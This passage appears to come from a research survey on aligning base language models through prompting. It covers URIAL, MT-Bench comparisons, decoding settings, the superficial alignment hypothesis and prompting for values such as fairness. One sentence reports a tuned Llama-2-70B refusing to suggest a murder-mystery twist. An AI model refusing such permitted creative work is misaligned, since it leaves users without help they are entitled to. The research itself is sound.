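If a few examples can replace much of tuning, tuning may change a model less than it appears to. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, 2023) measured the change one token at a time. They had a tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

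"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its tuned version on 1,000 questions. At each position in the tuned model's answers, the tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The models differed most on words such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "Remember", "sorry" and "cannot", which set the tone of an answer, organise it or introduce a refusal. They mostly agreed on words that carried facts, such as the name and weight of a dog breed. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

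The method overstates how similar the models would be in use, because the base model always continues the tuned model's words. After "Thank you for asking! The", even a base model goes on to answer the question. On the Bayesian account, such an opening is strong evidence about the speaker, which would explain why the differences shrink as the response continues. On its own, the base model might never write that opening. If disagreements were random, a base model that agreed on 77.7% of tokens would match ten tokens in a row only about 8% of the time.

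A small share of tokens can also change the meaning of an answer. In an answer of 300 tokens, 7.8% is about 23 tokens. These may be mostly pleasantries in an answer about dogs, but they may include "cannot" when a user wants help with a crime. Tuning that mostly changes style and safety words can therefore still greatly change the values an answer expresses.

### The URIAL prompt

Lin and colleagues used these findings to write a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens called URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment". It begins with rules, adapted from those for Meta's tuned Llama 2, that describe a helpful, polite, honest and harmless assistant that may refuse to answer. The prompt then gives three questions with answers. One is about renewable energy, and another is about how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. In the third, a user wants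 to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests better ways to deal with the theft.

Where it suits the question, a "restyled" answer opens with a friendly acknowledgement, gives a numbered list with a heading for each point, and closes with a short summary. Lin and colleagues had noticed that people often disliked a base model's answers when the prompt used plain examples, even when the facts were right.

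They tested the prompt on 1,000 instructions from existing collections, 800 of them ordinary and 200 designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4 scored answers to the ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the rest for safety. In a separate check, human annotators agreed with 87.8% of the automatic judgements about which of two answers was better.

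| Model | Average of the six scores | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base, no examples | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B, base, retrieved examples | 3.72 | 2.17 |
| Llama-2-7B, base, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.29 |
| Llama-2-7B, tuned | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B, base, URIAL | 4.63 | 4.92 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 4.44 | 4.75 |
| Llama-2-70B, base, URIAL | 4.74 | 4.96 |
| Llama-2-70B, tuned | 4.67 | 5.00 |

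URIAL scored higher than tuning with the two stronger base models. It also avoided some of tuning's side effects. For example, the tuned Llama-2-70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, while URIAL balanced helpfulness and caution better.

Retrieved examples made the small Llama model much more helpful but hardly any safer, which suggests that a helpful manner doesn't by itself make a model safe. URIAL added both a refusal and written rules, so the comparison doesn't show which of them improved safety. On Llama-2-70B, a version with only the renewable-energy example and the rules scored 4.88 for safety, compared with 1.50 with no examples or rules. So an example refusal was not necessary for safety, at least for a large base model.

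Lin and colleagues took their results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training mostly selects a style of answering. Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples with surprisingly good results. In Bayesian terms, the helpful assistant is already one of the base model's latent concepts, and tuning raises its prior probability while a prompt raises its posterior probability.

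When a prompt gets a good answer from a base model, it shows that the model already had the necessary ability, but not that tuning adds nothing else, since a tuned model may succeed on questions where every prompt fails. Lin and colleagues thought that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning.

### The re-test on MT-Bench

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used more models and an established benchmark, MT-Bench, to compare URIAL with tuning. The benchmark has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up, so the model must answer twice in one conversation. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. Only 8% of the instructions in URIAL's original evaluation came from MT-Bench.

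| Model | URIAL, first turn | Tuned, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, second turn | URIAL, average | Tuned, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 | 5.75 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 | 7.71 | 8.52 |
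| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

URIAL beat tuning on the first turn only for Llama-2-70B and the first version of Mistral-7B. Lin and colleagues had used both models and concluded that tuning matters less when the base model is strong, but results from newer models suggest the opposite. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the average score of the tuned 70-billion-parameter model rose from 7.20 to 8.74, while that of the base model with URIAL fell from 7.11 to 6.40.

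One possible reason is that developers became better at tuning. Another is that URIAL's examples suited the models available to its designers. In support of the second, Zhao and colleagues found that examples chosen for one model gave mixed results on others.

The gap extended beyond technical questions. With URIAL, Llama-3-70B scored 4.35 for coding and 3.80 for mathematics, compared with 7.85 and 7.35 after tuning. On the humanities, GPT-4's base model scored 5.93 with URIAL, while the tuned GPT-4 scored 9.95. The base model is unlikely to have lacked so much of the relevant knowledge, so the prompt probably failed to elicit it reliably.

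### The effect of decoding

Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text, and experimenters can change its settings. One setting, the temperature T, replaces each token's probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 0.66. At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the most probable token. A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely.

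Lin and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and a repetition penalty of 1.15. Zhao and colleagues found that with these settings, the base model of Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench without any examples, and URIAL raised this only to 7.00. At higher temperatures the base model did much worse, while the tuned model scored about the same at every setting.

A base model gives some probability to many continuations that an assistant would not write, and each token it samples could start one. If 1 token in 1,000 sent an answer off course, 18% of 200-token answers would go off course. At 1 token in 50, 98% would. Always taking the most probable token avoids this sampling, while tuning reduces the risk by changing the probabilities. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) compares base and tuned Llama models by their "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next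 tokens, which would be 4 if every step were an even choice among four tokens. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis that builds on this work, tuning sharply concentrates probability at the start of an answer, which makes outputs more stable.

Han sampled from the base model at a temperature of 0.7, so its 11.4% win rate without examples may be partly due to the decoding settings. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for every model, so their comparisons do not have this problem.

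The small gain from examples on MT-Bench may also be specific to that benchmark. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Without examples, Zhao and colleagues' base Mistral model won 2.9% of these comparisons. One random example from a high-quality dataset raised this to 12.0%, and ten raised it to 14.9%. Examples still improve a base model's answers, even though good decoding can make them passable.

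### Rules, examples and the match between question and answer

To see which parts of URIAL mattered, Zhao and colleagues tried every subset of its three examples on Mistral-7B v0.2, with and without the rules. First-turn MT-Bench scores rose with the number of examples, but the rules had no clear effect. This result is weak evidence about whether instructions on values help. Zhao and colleagues describe the rules as covering honesty and harmlessness, but the prompt they print contains only instructions to give well-structured, comprehensive answers. MT-Bench also has no category for harmful requests.

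Rules do make a difference on harmful requests. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) added URIAL's rules and examples separately to the prompts of base Llama 2 models and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the safety scores for these answers. All the prompts used URIAL's headings to mark questions and answers.

| Model | Headings only | With rules | With examples | With both |
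|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.47 | 3.19 | 4.75 | 4.97 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.74 | 3.78 | 4.81 | 4.95 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.74 | 4.43 | 4.97 | 5.00 |

Examples had the larger effect, but the rules alone also made every model much safer, especially the largest. With the examples in place, there was little left to improve, and adding the rules made the two smaller models' answers slightly less helpful.

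Zhao and colleagues next tested whether each answer had to match its question. In classification, random labels had done little harm. They gave base models questions without answers, answers without questions, or questions paired with answers to other questions. In the "shifted" condition, every correct answer was still in the prompt but appeared one question late. The table gives first-turn scores on MT-Bench for prompts with six examples.

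| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Correct pairs | 7.43 | 7.81 |
| Answers shifted by one question | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from the same category | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Random answers from other categories | 1.50 | 4.36 |

With each example question paired with its own answer, Llama scored 7.81 on MT-Bench. When the same answers followed the wrong questions, it scored 2.13, barely above the minimum of 1. The first score may be slightly inflated, because the researchers had selected three of the six examples for their effect on MT-Bench, but this can't explain a difference of more than five points.

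The models seem to have learned how answers relate to questions, not only the style of the answers. If they had copied only the style, the shifted prompt should have worked about as well as the answers alone, since it contained the same answers. On the Bayesian account, a prompt with answers only doesn't change the model's usual expectation that an answer fits its question. Mismatched pairs are evidence for a speaker who ignores the question, and more pairs are stronger evidence. Llama's results fit this well, since three shifted pairs lowered its score only to 5.69. Mistral's results don't, because it did slightly worse with three shifted pairs (5.04) than with six.

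A more flexible form of copying could also explain the drop, if the model copied the pattern "an unrelated answer follows". Even so, examples in an assistant prompt do more than show a format. Demonstrations of a value presumably also need answers that address their questions, since an answer that illustrates honesty but ignores its question may teach the model to be irrelevant.

### Follow-up questions

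URIAL's weakest results were on the second turn of a conversation. Each of its examples contains one question and one answer, and adding more such examples lowered the second-turn score, eventually below the base model's score with no examples. If the model treats the prompt as evidence about the kind of text it is continuing, the score fell because every example is evidence that a conversation ends after one answer.

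Zhao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o add a follow-up question and answer to each of URIAL's examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Leaving URIAL's examples unchanged and adding three two-turn examples from another dataset, under a separate heading, raised it from 5.31 to 6.71, about one point below the tuned model's 7.73. On Mistral-7B v0.2, extending URIAL's examples raised the score only from 5.55 to 5.68, while adding the three new ones raised it to 6.31, again about one point below the tuned model's 7.21. Adding six examples did no better than adding three.

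Lin and colleagues had reported, based on a case study, that URIAL could handle conversations. The scores show how misleading a few good conversations can be. Handling conversations matters in practice for values, because users often challenge a refusal or add details after the first answer. None of these experiments tested whether a model keeps to its prompted values when users do this.

### More examples or fine-tuning

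Zhao and colleagues tested whether using many more than three examples would help further. They drew examples at random from SkillMix, a dataset of 4,000 instructions with answers written by a strong model. Mistral's prompt could hold up to 50 examples and Llama's up to 250. First-turn scores rose until the prompt had 10 to 30 examples and then levelled off, and Llama's declined slightly beyond 100. Adding one well-chosen example to URIAL raised Llama's score from 6.95 to 7.61, about as high as it got with any number of random examples.

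The Bayesian account predicts a plateau once the model has identified the speaker. In the cautious-adviser example, five demonstrations brought the probability of recommending a doctor to 0.84, and infinitely many could only bring it to 0.90, the adviser's own rate. More examples raise the probability that the model assigns to the adviser, but they don't change how often the adviser recommends a doctor. The same plateau would also appear if small models made poor use of long prompts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model can infer a style of response from examples, but that the signal is too weak for it to benefit from many examples.

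Fine-tuning kept improving with more examples after prompting had stopped. The researchers fine-tuned the same base models on between 3 and 4,000 of the SkillMix examples. For Mistral, the two methods gave almost the same first-turn scores up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning did better beyond that. For Llama, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt. A developer with a few dozen good examples therefore loses little on single questions by putting them in the prompt instead of fine-tuning.

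Fine-tuning was clearly better on the second turn, even though its training examples also had only one turn. The fine-tuned models had learned something that carried over to conversations, unlike the format the prompted models had learned. The quality of the examples mattered for both methods, which did considerably worse with Evol-Instruct, an older and less carefully curated dataset.

The two methods also changed the models' probabilities differently. Zhao and colleagues compared the base model's next-token probabilities on 25 answers with those of a prompted version and a fine-tuned version. With URIAL, the probabilities differed considerably from the base model's for the first few tokens and then hardly at all. After fine-tuning, even on three examples, the difference persisted throughout the answer.

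Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, developed a method that uses examples only to start an answer. A base model wrote the first ten tokens with examples in the prompt. They then replaced the examples with some of the network's internal activity, taken from the markers between question and answer. The model finished its answers up to 5.45 times faster than with the examples in place, and the answers were better on average. The examples were apparently no longer needed in the prompt after the first ten tokens, although the transferred activity still carried some of their effect.

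This makes prompting efficient but may also make it fragile. If the examples mainly influence how an answer opens, a value that matters only later, such as admitting doubt about the last step of an argument, will appear only if the opening leads to it. These studies did not measure where in an answer a value appears.

### How much of a tuned model's behaviour a prompt recovers

A high score doesn't show that a prompted base model gives the same answers as a tuned one. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the answers directly in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, using 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models. Their questions, such as who the greatest woman in history was, had more than one reasonable answer. They measured similarity as the number of word stems two answers share, divided by the number of distinct stems across the two.

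The researchers made the prompt more informative in three steps. They first replaced URIAL's human-written answers with the tuned model's own, then chose examples similar to the test question, and finally added a short summary of the tuned model's answer to that question. Each step brought the base model's answers closer to the tuned model's. For Llama 2, the best prompts produced an average similarity between the two models' answers of 0.33 on general open-ended questions and 0.31 on controversial ones. Two answers by the tuned model to the same question had average similarities of 0.34 and 0.36, respectively.

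Lake and colleagues conclude that the base model could already produce what the tuned model says, which supports the superficial alignment hypothesis. But their comparison favours this conclusion. The summary tells the base model much of what to write, and they compared the most similar of five base model answers with an average for the tuned model. The result shows that the base model can produce answers like the tuned model's, but not that a user who can't see the tuned model's answer could write a prompt that reliably produces it.

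The researchers also asked the models controversial yes-or-no questions, repeating each one several times. Base Llama 2 usually took one side in each answer, but not always the same side. The tuned model answered consistently, usually presenting both sides in a single answer. URIAL made the base model's answers more like the tuned model's. The material in the base model's answers that the tuned model left out was mostly unhelpful, and the researchers found no sign that tuning had suppressed particular viewpoints on these questions. Someone who tests a base model's values by sampling only one answer could still mistake a random choice of side for a settled opinion.

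### Base models of 2025 and 2026

Newer tests give the superficial alignment hypothesis a more exact form. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how much information has to be added to a model before it performs a task well. They define the complexity of a task T, at a level of performance δ and given a model with weights θ, as

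C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

A program can contain a prompt, training data or additional weights, so the definition allows prompting and fine-tuning to be compared by program length. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available. No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the measured lengths are upper bounds on the shortest possible length.

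The researchers tested SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two Olmo3 models, with 7 and 32 billion. The unmodified base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, roughly the size of a long paragraph, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Prompts with examples, including URIAL, dominated among the shortest programs and generally brought modest gains. Further improvement required training data or additional weights.

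Following instructions required much more information. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, the base Olmo3-7B needed about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, to reach its best result. For the tuned version, programs longer than 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, gave almost no further improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible, and that later training lets the model reach it with little added information. Some of the tuned model's advantage may come from tuning data that included training material for the same benchmarks. Still, the result suggests why a short prompt often performs worse than tuning even when the base model has the ability.

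Modern base models may also be easier to prompt into acting as assistants than the models of 2020 were, because developers often add instruction data before any official tuning and the web now contains many conversations with chatbots. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) note that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output. They treat OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of this contamination.

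On the Bayesian account, such transcripts raise the assistant's prior probability, so a few examples, or even a plain question, can be enough to select it. This may be why Mistral-7B v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B scored above 6 on MT-Bench without examples. Huang and colleagues measured only 2.75 on the first turn for base Llama-2-7B, but they added no prompt and used a different judging setup, so the scores are only roughly comparable. If the explanation is right, URIAL's success on such models is weak evidence that ordinary human text alone teaches a model to act as an assistant.

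Tuning also has drawbacks, which is one reason to keep prompting base models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models predicted people's behaviour better than their tuned versions in nearly every comparison, and that the gap grew over successive generations of the Qwen models. A base model may therefore be the better starting point if the aim is only to reproduce what members of a group would say, but it lacks some of what tuning provides for an assistant that should act on stated values.

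### What a value prompt needs from the base model

A base model has to answer questions before values can shape its answers. It must recognise a question, respond to it and stop, instead of adding more questions. Many base models can now do this with a few well-matched examples or sensible decoding.

To follow a value instruction, the model must also treat a sentence in the prompt as something to act on, and examples can even make it worse at this. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 on IFEval and averaged four accuracy rates to get its score.

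| Model | Base, no added prompt | Base, URIAL | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.5 | 20.6 | 41.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 30.0 | 25.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 30.9 | 31.1 | 45.5 |

URIAL made the two smaller models sound more like an assistant but worse at following explicit instructions. Its long, friendly lists may have outweighed requests for something else. A model like this could be polite about every subject and still ignore an unusual value stated in the prompt.

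Tuning seems to help models use examples too, at least on narrow tasks. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on detecting illicit advertising, with 32 examples in the prompt. The tuned versions were more accurate than the base versions and stuck more closely to the required output. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on open-ended questions, however, URIAL slightly lowered a tuned Mistral model's scores, presumably because the model already answered well.

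The model must also use the information it represents when it answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether six base models and their tuned versions could judge if statements were true, including statements containing "not". Simple classifiers could identify true statements almost perfectly from every model's internal activity. But several base models answered poorly on the negated statements, and tuning fixed this. A prompt that asks for honesty can have little effect on a model that represents the truth but doesn't use it in its answers.

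Tuning does not always help. It made the models less accurate on average at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, even though the information was available internally. Laubrock finds the results largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, because tuning mostly changed how models used their representations of a text. But the change also affected earlier steps of processing, not just the last ones, and it could make a judgement much better or much worse.

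The same study includes a direct test of how strongly models respond to a stated fact. The prompt gave the share of texts that an AI had written. If that share rises from 50% to 80%, the prior odds rise from 1 to 4, so by Bayes' rule the log-odds that an AI wrote any given text should rise by log 4. Base models shifted their judgements by less than this, and most tuned models by more. If value instructions work similarly, the same instruction will have too little effect on a base model and too much on its tuned version.

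A prompt meant to make a base model follow a value may fail for reasons unrelated to that value. An experimenter can check this by putting a neutral instruction, such as a word limit, in the same place in the prompt. If the model ignores that instruction too, its failure to follow the value is weak evidence about whether it can represent or express the value.

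## Naming values in the prompt

Instruction-tuned models follow explicit instructions better than base models, so most experiments that name values in the prompt use tuned models. The simplest experiments add a sentence to a question, asking for an answer that respects some value, and measure how much the answers change.

### Asking for an unbiased answer

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic assistant models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. It also varied the amount of training on human preferences, from 50 to 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

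The first experiment used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a ride, and the model has to choose who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't contain this information, so the correct choice is "can't be determined". The bias score is 0 for a model with no bias and 1 for a model whose answers all follow negative stereotypes. The first of three prompts contained only the question. The second added a request for an answer that "is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". The third also had the model write out how to avoid bias before it answered.

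In the largest model, the request alone reduced the bias score by about 43%, and the request with written reasoning reduced it by about 84%. More preference training lowered the score with every prompt, most of all with the request alone. The researchers relied on what the model had learned about the word "bias" in training and didn't define it in the prompt.

Ganguli and colleagues concluded that this ability appears at 22 billion parameters. On BBQ the threshold means little, because smaller models scored near zero without any request and so had no bias to reduce. Their second experiment is better evidence. Models filled in a missing pronoun in sentences about people's jobs, such as "The nurse notified the patient that _ shift would be ending in an hour". At every size, the probability of a female pronoun correlated at about 0.6 with the share of women in the job. A request to avoid gender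 stereotypes lowered this correlation only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. When the largest model also wrote out its reasoning, the correlation fell close to zero, mainly because the model chose "their". When the prompt instead included the share of women in each job and a request to match it, the correlation rose to nearly 1.

In the third experiment, a law professor asked whether to admit a student to a class, and the researchers changed only the student's race. The prompt asked for a recommendation that ignored race and gender. After 50 training steps, the largest model was still 15 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than a white one. The gap closed at about 600 steps, but after 1,000 steps the model was 10 points more likely to recommend a Black student, so it clearly wasn't ignoring race as the prompt had asked. The equal rates at 600 steps may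 only mark the point where one bias gave way to the opposite one.

Later work found the same ability in much smaller models. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, tested open models with 355 million to 70 billion parameters. Phi-3, a safety-trained model with 3.8 billion parameters, improved when asked to avoid bias and did better on BBQ than every Llama 2 model tested. The models came from four families, so this comparison can't separate the effects of size and training.

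More specific requests worked better. Asking a model to avoid stereotypes about occupations helped more than asking it to avoid bias in general. All models with at least 3.8 billion parameters scored perfectly when asked to use "they", but the test counted "they" as the fair answer, so the prompt contained the answer. The researchers also used only BBQ questions that don't give enough information to answer them. A model that had just become more likely to say it couldn't tell, whatever the question, would score well on these. Ganguli and colleagues had ruled this out for their models by checking that accuracy stayed high on questions with enough information.

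Asking for biased answers made the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models more biased on every task, much as InstructGPT became more toxic when asked to be.

Researchers call this ability "moral self-correction", but the models in these experiments mostly received the request before they answered. Correcting an answer already written seems to be harder. *Self-Debias* (2026) reports that prompting models to correct themselves lowered their average score on fairness and reasoning tests by 13.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 9.5 for Llama-3.1. A model trained to correct itself improved slightly, from 81.7 to 82.1. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) similarly concludes that models make poor use of outside feedback on their answers.

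### Asking for several values at once

People usually want an answer to respect more than one value. Many researchers take their lists from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic human values has ten:

- self-direction: independent thought and action
- stimulation: excitement, novelty and challenge
- hedonism: pleasure
- achievement: personal success by social standards
- power: status and control over people and resources
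- security: safety and stability
- conformity: restraint from actions that upset others or break social norms
- tradition: respect for the customs of one's culture or religion
- benevolence: the welfare of people close to oneself
- universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature

Some of these values conflict, as stimulation and tradition may in advice about moving abroad. In *PICACO*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to honour several values in one answer, and it neglected some of them. They call this problem the "instruction bottleneck".

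A list of values may fail partly because it doesn't specify what to give up. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) compared two prompts that named the values a user cared about most. One also named values that mattered less to the user, with an instruction to rank them lower. The correlation between the model's output and the user's value profile was 0.363 with this addition and 0.295 without it.

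PICACO instead searches for a better wording of the instruction, without changing the model's weights. Its objective comes from total correlation, which measures how strongly several variables depend on one another. It is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

TC(v₁ … v_K) = Σ H(vₖ) − H(v₁ … v_K)

Suppose two values are each present in half of all answers and always appear together. Each value has an entropy of 1 bit, and the pair also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the values were independent, the pair would have an entropy of 2 bits and the total correlation would be zero.

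PICACO's objective is the part of this dependence that the response y accounts for, given a task x and an instruction e:

TCₑ(V, y | x) = Σ Iₑ(vₖ; y | x) − Iₑ(V; y | x)

Here V is the whole set of values, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, a response that reveals both values provides 1 bit about each and 1 bit about the pair, which again gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

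The objective is a loose fit for the problem. If the two values were independent, a response that expressed both perfectly would get 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The derivation also fixes the target values in advance, and a fixed quantity has no entropy, so strictly no response can carry information about it. The formula is better understood as the motivation for a simpler score, which the search actually uses:

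score(y) = β Σ log q(vₖ | x, y) − log r(s | x, y)

In this score, q is an evaluator's estimate of how well the response expresses a value, and β sets how much that estimate counts. The second term penalises copying, since r measures how much of the response comes from s, a set of sample texts that express the values. The logarithms favour responses that express the values evenly. For two values, estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 contribute log 0.09, or −2.41, while estimates of 0.5 for both contribute log 0.25, or −1.39.

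The search repeats three steps, up to ten times:

1. The model answers 50 tasks with the current instruction in its prompt.
2. GPT-4o-mini estimates how well each answer expresses each value, and a measure of text similarity checks for copying. The program keeps the ten best answers to each task.
3. The program generates new instructions and selects the one that makes the best answers most probable. A further term, based on answers written without any instruction, penalises instructions that lead to more copying.

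Jiang and colleagues tested the result on 800 new tasks for each set of values. The "Confucian" set contained benevolence, conformity, tradition and security. The "liberal" set contained universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation. A third set combined eight requirements for helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it conformed to the values. For the Confucian and liberal sets, the researchers weighted this score by the answer's relevance to the question.

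They compared PICACO with nine other methods. The table includes three of these: the plain value instruction from Ganguli and colleagues, URIAL with its hand-written instructions and demonstrations, and OPRO, which, like PICACO, searches automatically for better instructions.

| Model and prompt | Confucian | Liberal | Helpful and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, question only | 3.41 | 2.66 | 3.89 |
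| GPT-3.5 Turbo, value instruction | 3.31 | 2.73 | 4.08 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, URIAL | 3.62 | 3.03 | 4.10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, OPRO | 3.71 | 2.96 | 4.29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, PICACO | 3.79 | 3.14 | 4.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, question only | 3.29 | 2.67 | 3.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, value instruction | 3.16 | 2.65 | 3.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, URIAL | 3.53 | 3.03 | 4.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OPRO | 3.44 | 2.93 | 4.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PICACO | 3.47 | 2.99 | 4.11 |

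Both models gave slightly worse answers with a plain instruction to follow the Confucian values than with no instruction. PICACO was the best method for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Confucian and liberal sets, but with Llama, URIAL did better on both. URIAL's advantage may not hold on other kinds of task. On 72 tasks from a different benchmark, including creative writing and replies to online threads, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2.65 on the Confucian set with URIAL, 3.49 with no instruction and 3.60 with PICACO.

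Scores tended to fall as the number of values rose from two to eight, both with PICACO and with simpler prompts. Careful wording may matter less for stronger models. The plain value instruction worked much better with o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, than with the two older models, although PICACO still brought the largest gain.

### Checking an answer against principles

An instruction at the start of a prompt can't correct mistakes in the answer that follows, however well it is worded. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model check its own work. The model first answers with a list of principles in its prompt, then rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating is below 3, it critiques and revises the answer. The method works entirely through prompting, without training.

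In the paper's example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect their family. The first answer lists legal sellers and recommends checking local rules. The model gives this answer a 2 for considering different cultural perspectives and adds a paragraph about how communities differ over gun ownership.

Bell and colleagues used 500 prompts from each of two collections designed to provoke harmful answers. They wrote two lists, one of 12 principles and one of 10, and chose unusual principles that the models were unlikely to have trained on, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context. GPT-4.1 rated the answers, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. The table gives the percentage of answers that violated each principle, averaged over the list.

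| Model | 12 principles, prompt only | 12 principles, Reflect | 10 principles, prompt only | 10 principles, Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 7.7 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4.0 | 2.9 | 13.8 | 7.7 |

Reflect reduced violations in every case. The averages understate how often an answer breaks at least one principle. If violations were independent, a rate of 7.7% on each of 12 principles would mean that 62% of answers broke at least one, and a rate of 3.5% would mean about 35% did.

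Bell and colleagues say Reflect is better than "standard few-shot prompting", but the baseline in these results is the model's first answer, written with the principles in its prompt and no demonstrations. The results therefore show that checking and revising the answer works better than only naming the principles, but not that it works better than a prompt with good examples.

With the list of 12 principles, Reflect used five times as many tokens as the first answer alone. A more thorough critique-and-revision method, adapted from earlier work, used 9.8 times as many and cut GPT-4.1 Mini's violations further, to 1.8%. With a list that covered only helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Reflect lowered the model's violation rate from 0.27% to 0.20%, using 3.7 times as many tokens as the first answer. The extra tokens are worthwhile mainly for principles that a model doesn't already follow.

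Reflect's success seems to conflict with the losses that *Self-Debias* reports. One difference is that Reflect revises an answer only when the model has found a specific fault in it. Bell and colleagues note that unnecessary revision can make a good answer worse. Another is that many of their principles can be met by adding something to the answer, whereas correcting a biased choice means changing the answer itself.

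### Setting the strength of a value

A user may want an answer to give a value some weight without letting it dominate. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prompt can control that weight. They told ten models to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something, and compared the results with the models' usual answers. The test covered 32 values, rights and duties and used 500 questions.

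To measure the strength of a value, they first had several models rate texts from −10 (strong opposition) to 10 (strong support). The ratings were unstable. For 48% of the texts, some models gave a positive score and others a negative one. Rankings were more consistent, with a figure of 29%, and agreed better with human labels. The researchers therefore had models compare thousands of texts and fitted a strength θ to each, so that the probability of ranking text i above text j is

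exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

The probability is 0.5 when the strengths are equal and 0.73 when they differ by 1. To score a new answer, a judge model ranks it among five texts of known strength, then repeats this with other texts. An answer that usually ranks above texts of strength 4 and below texts of strength 7 gets a score between the two.

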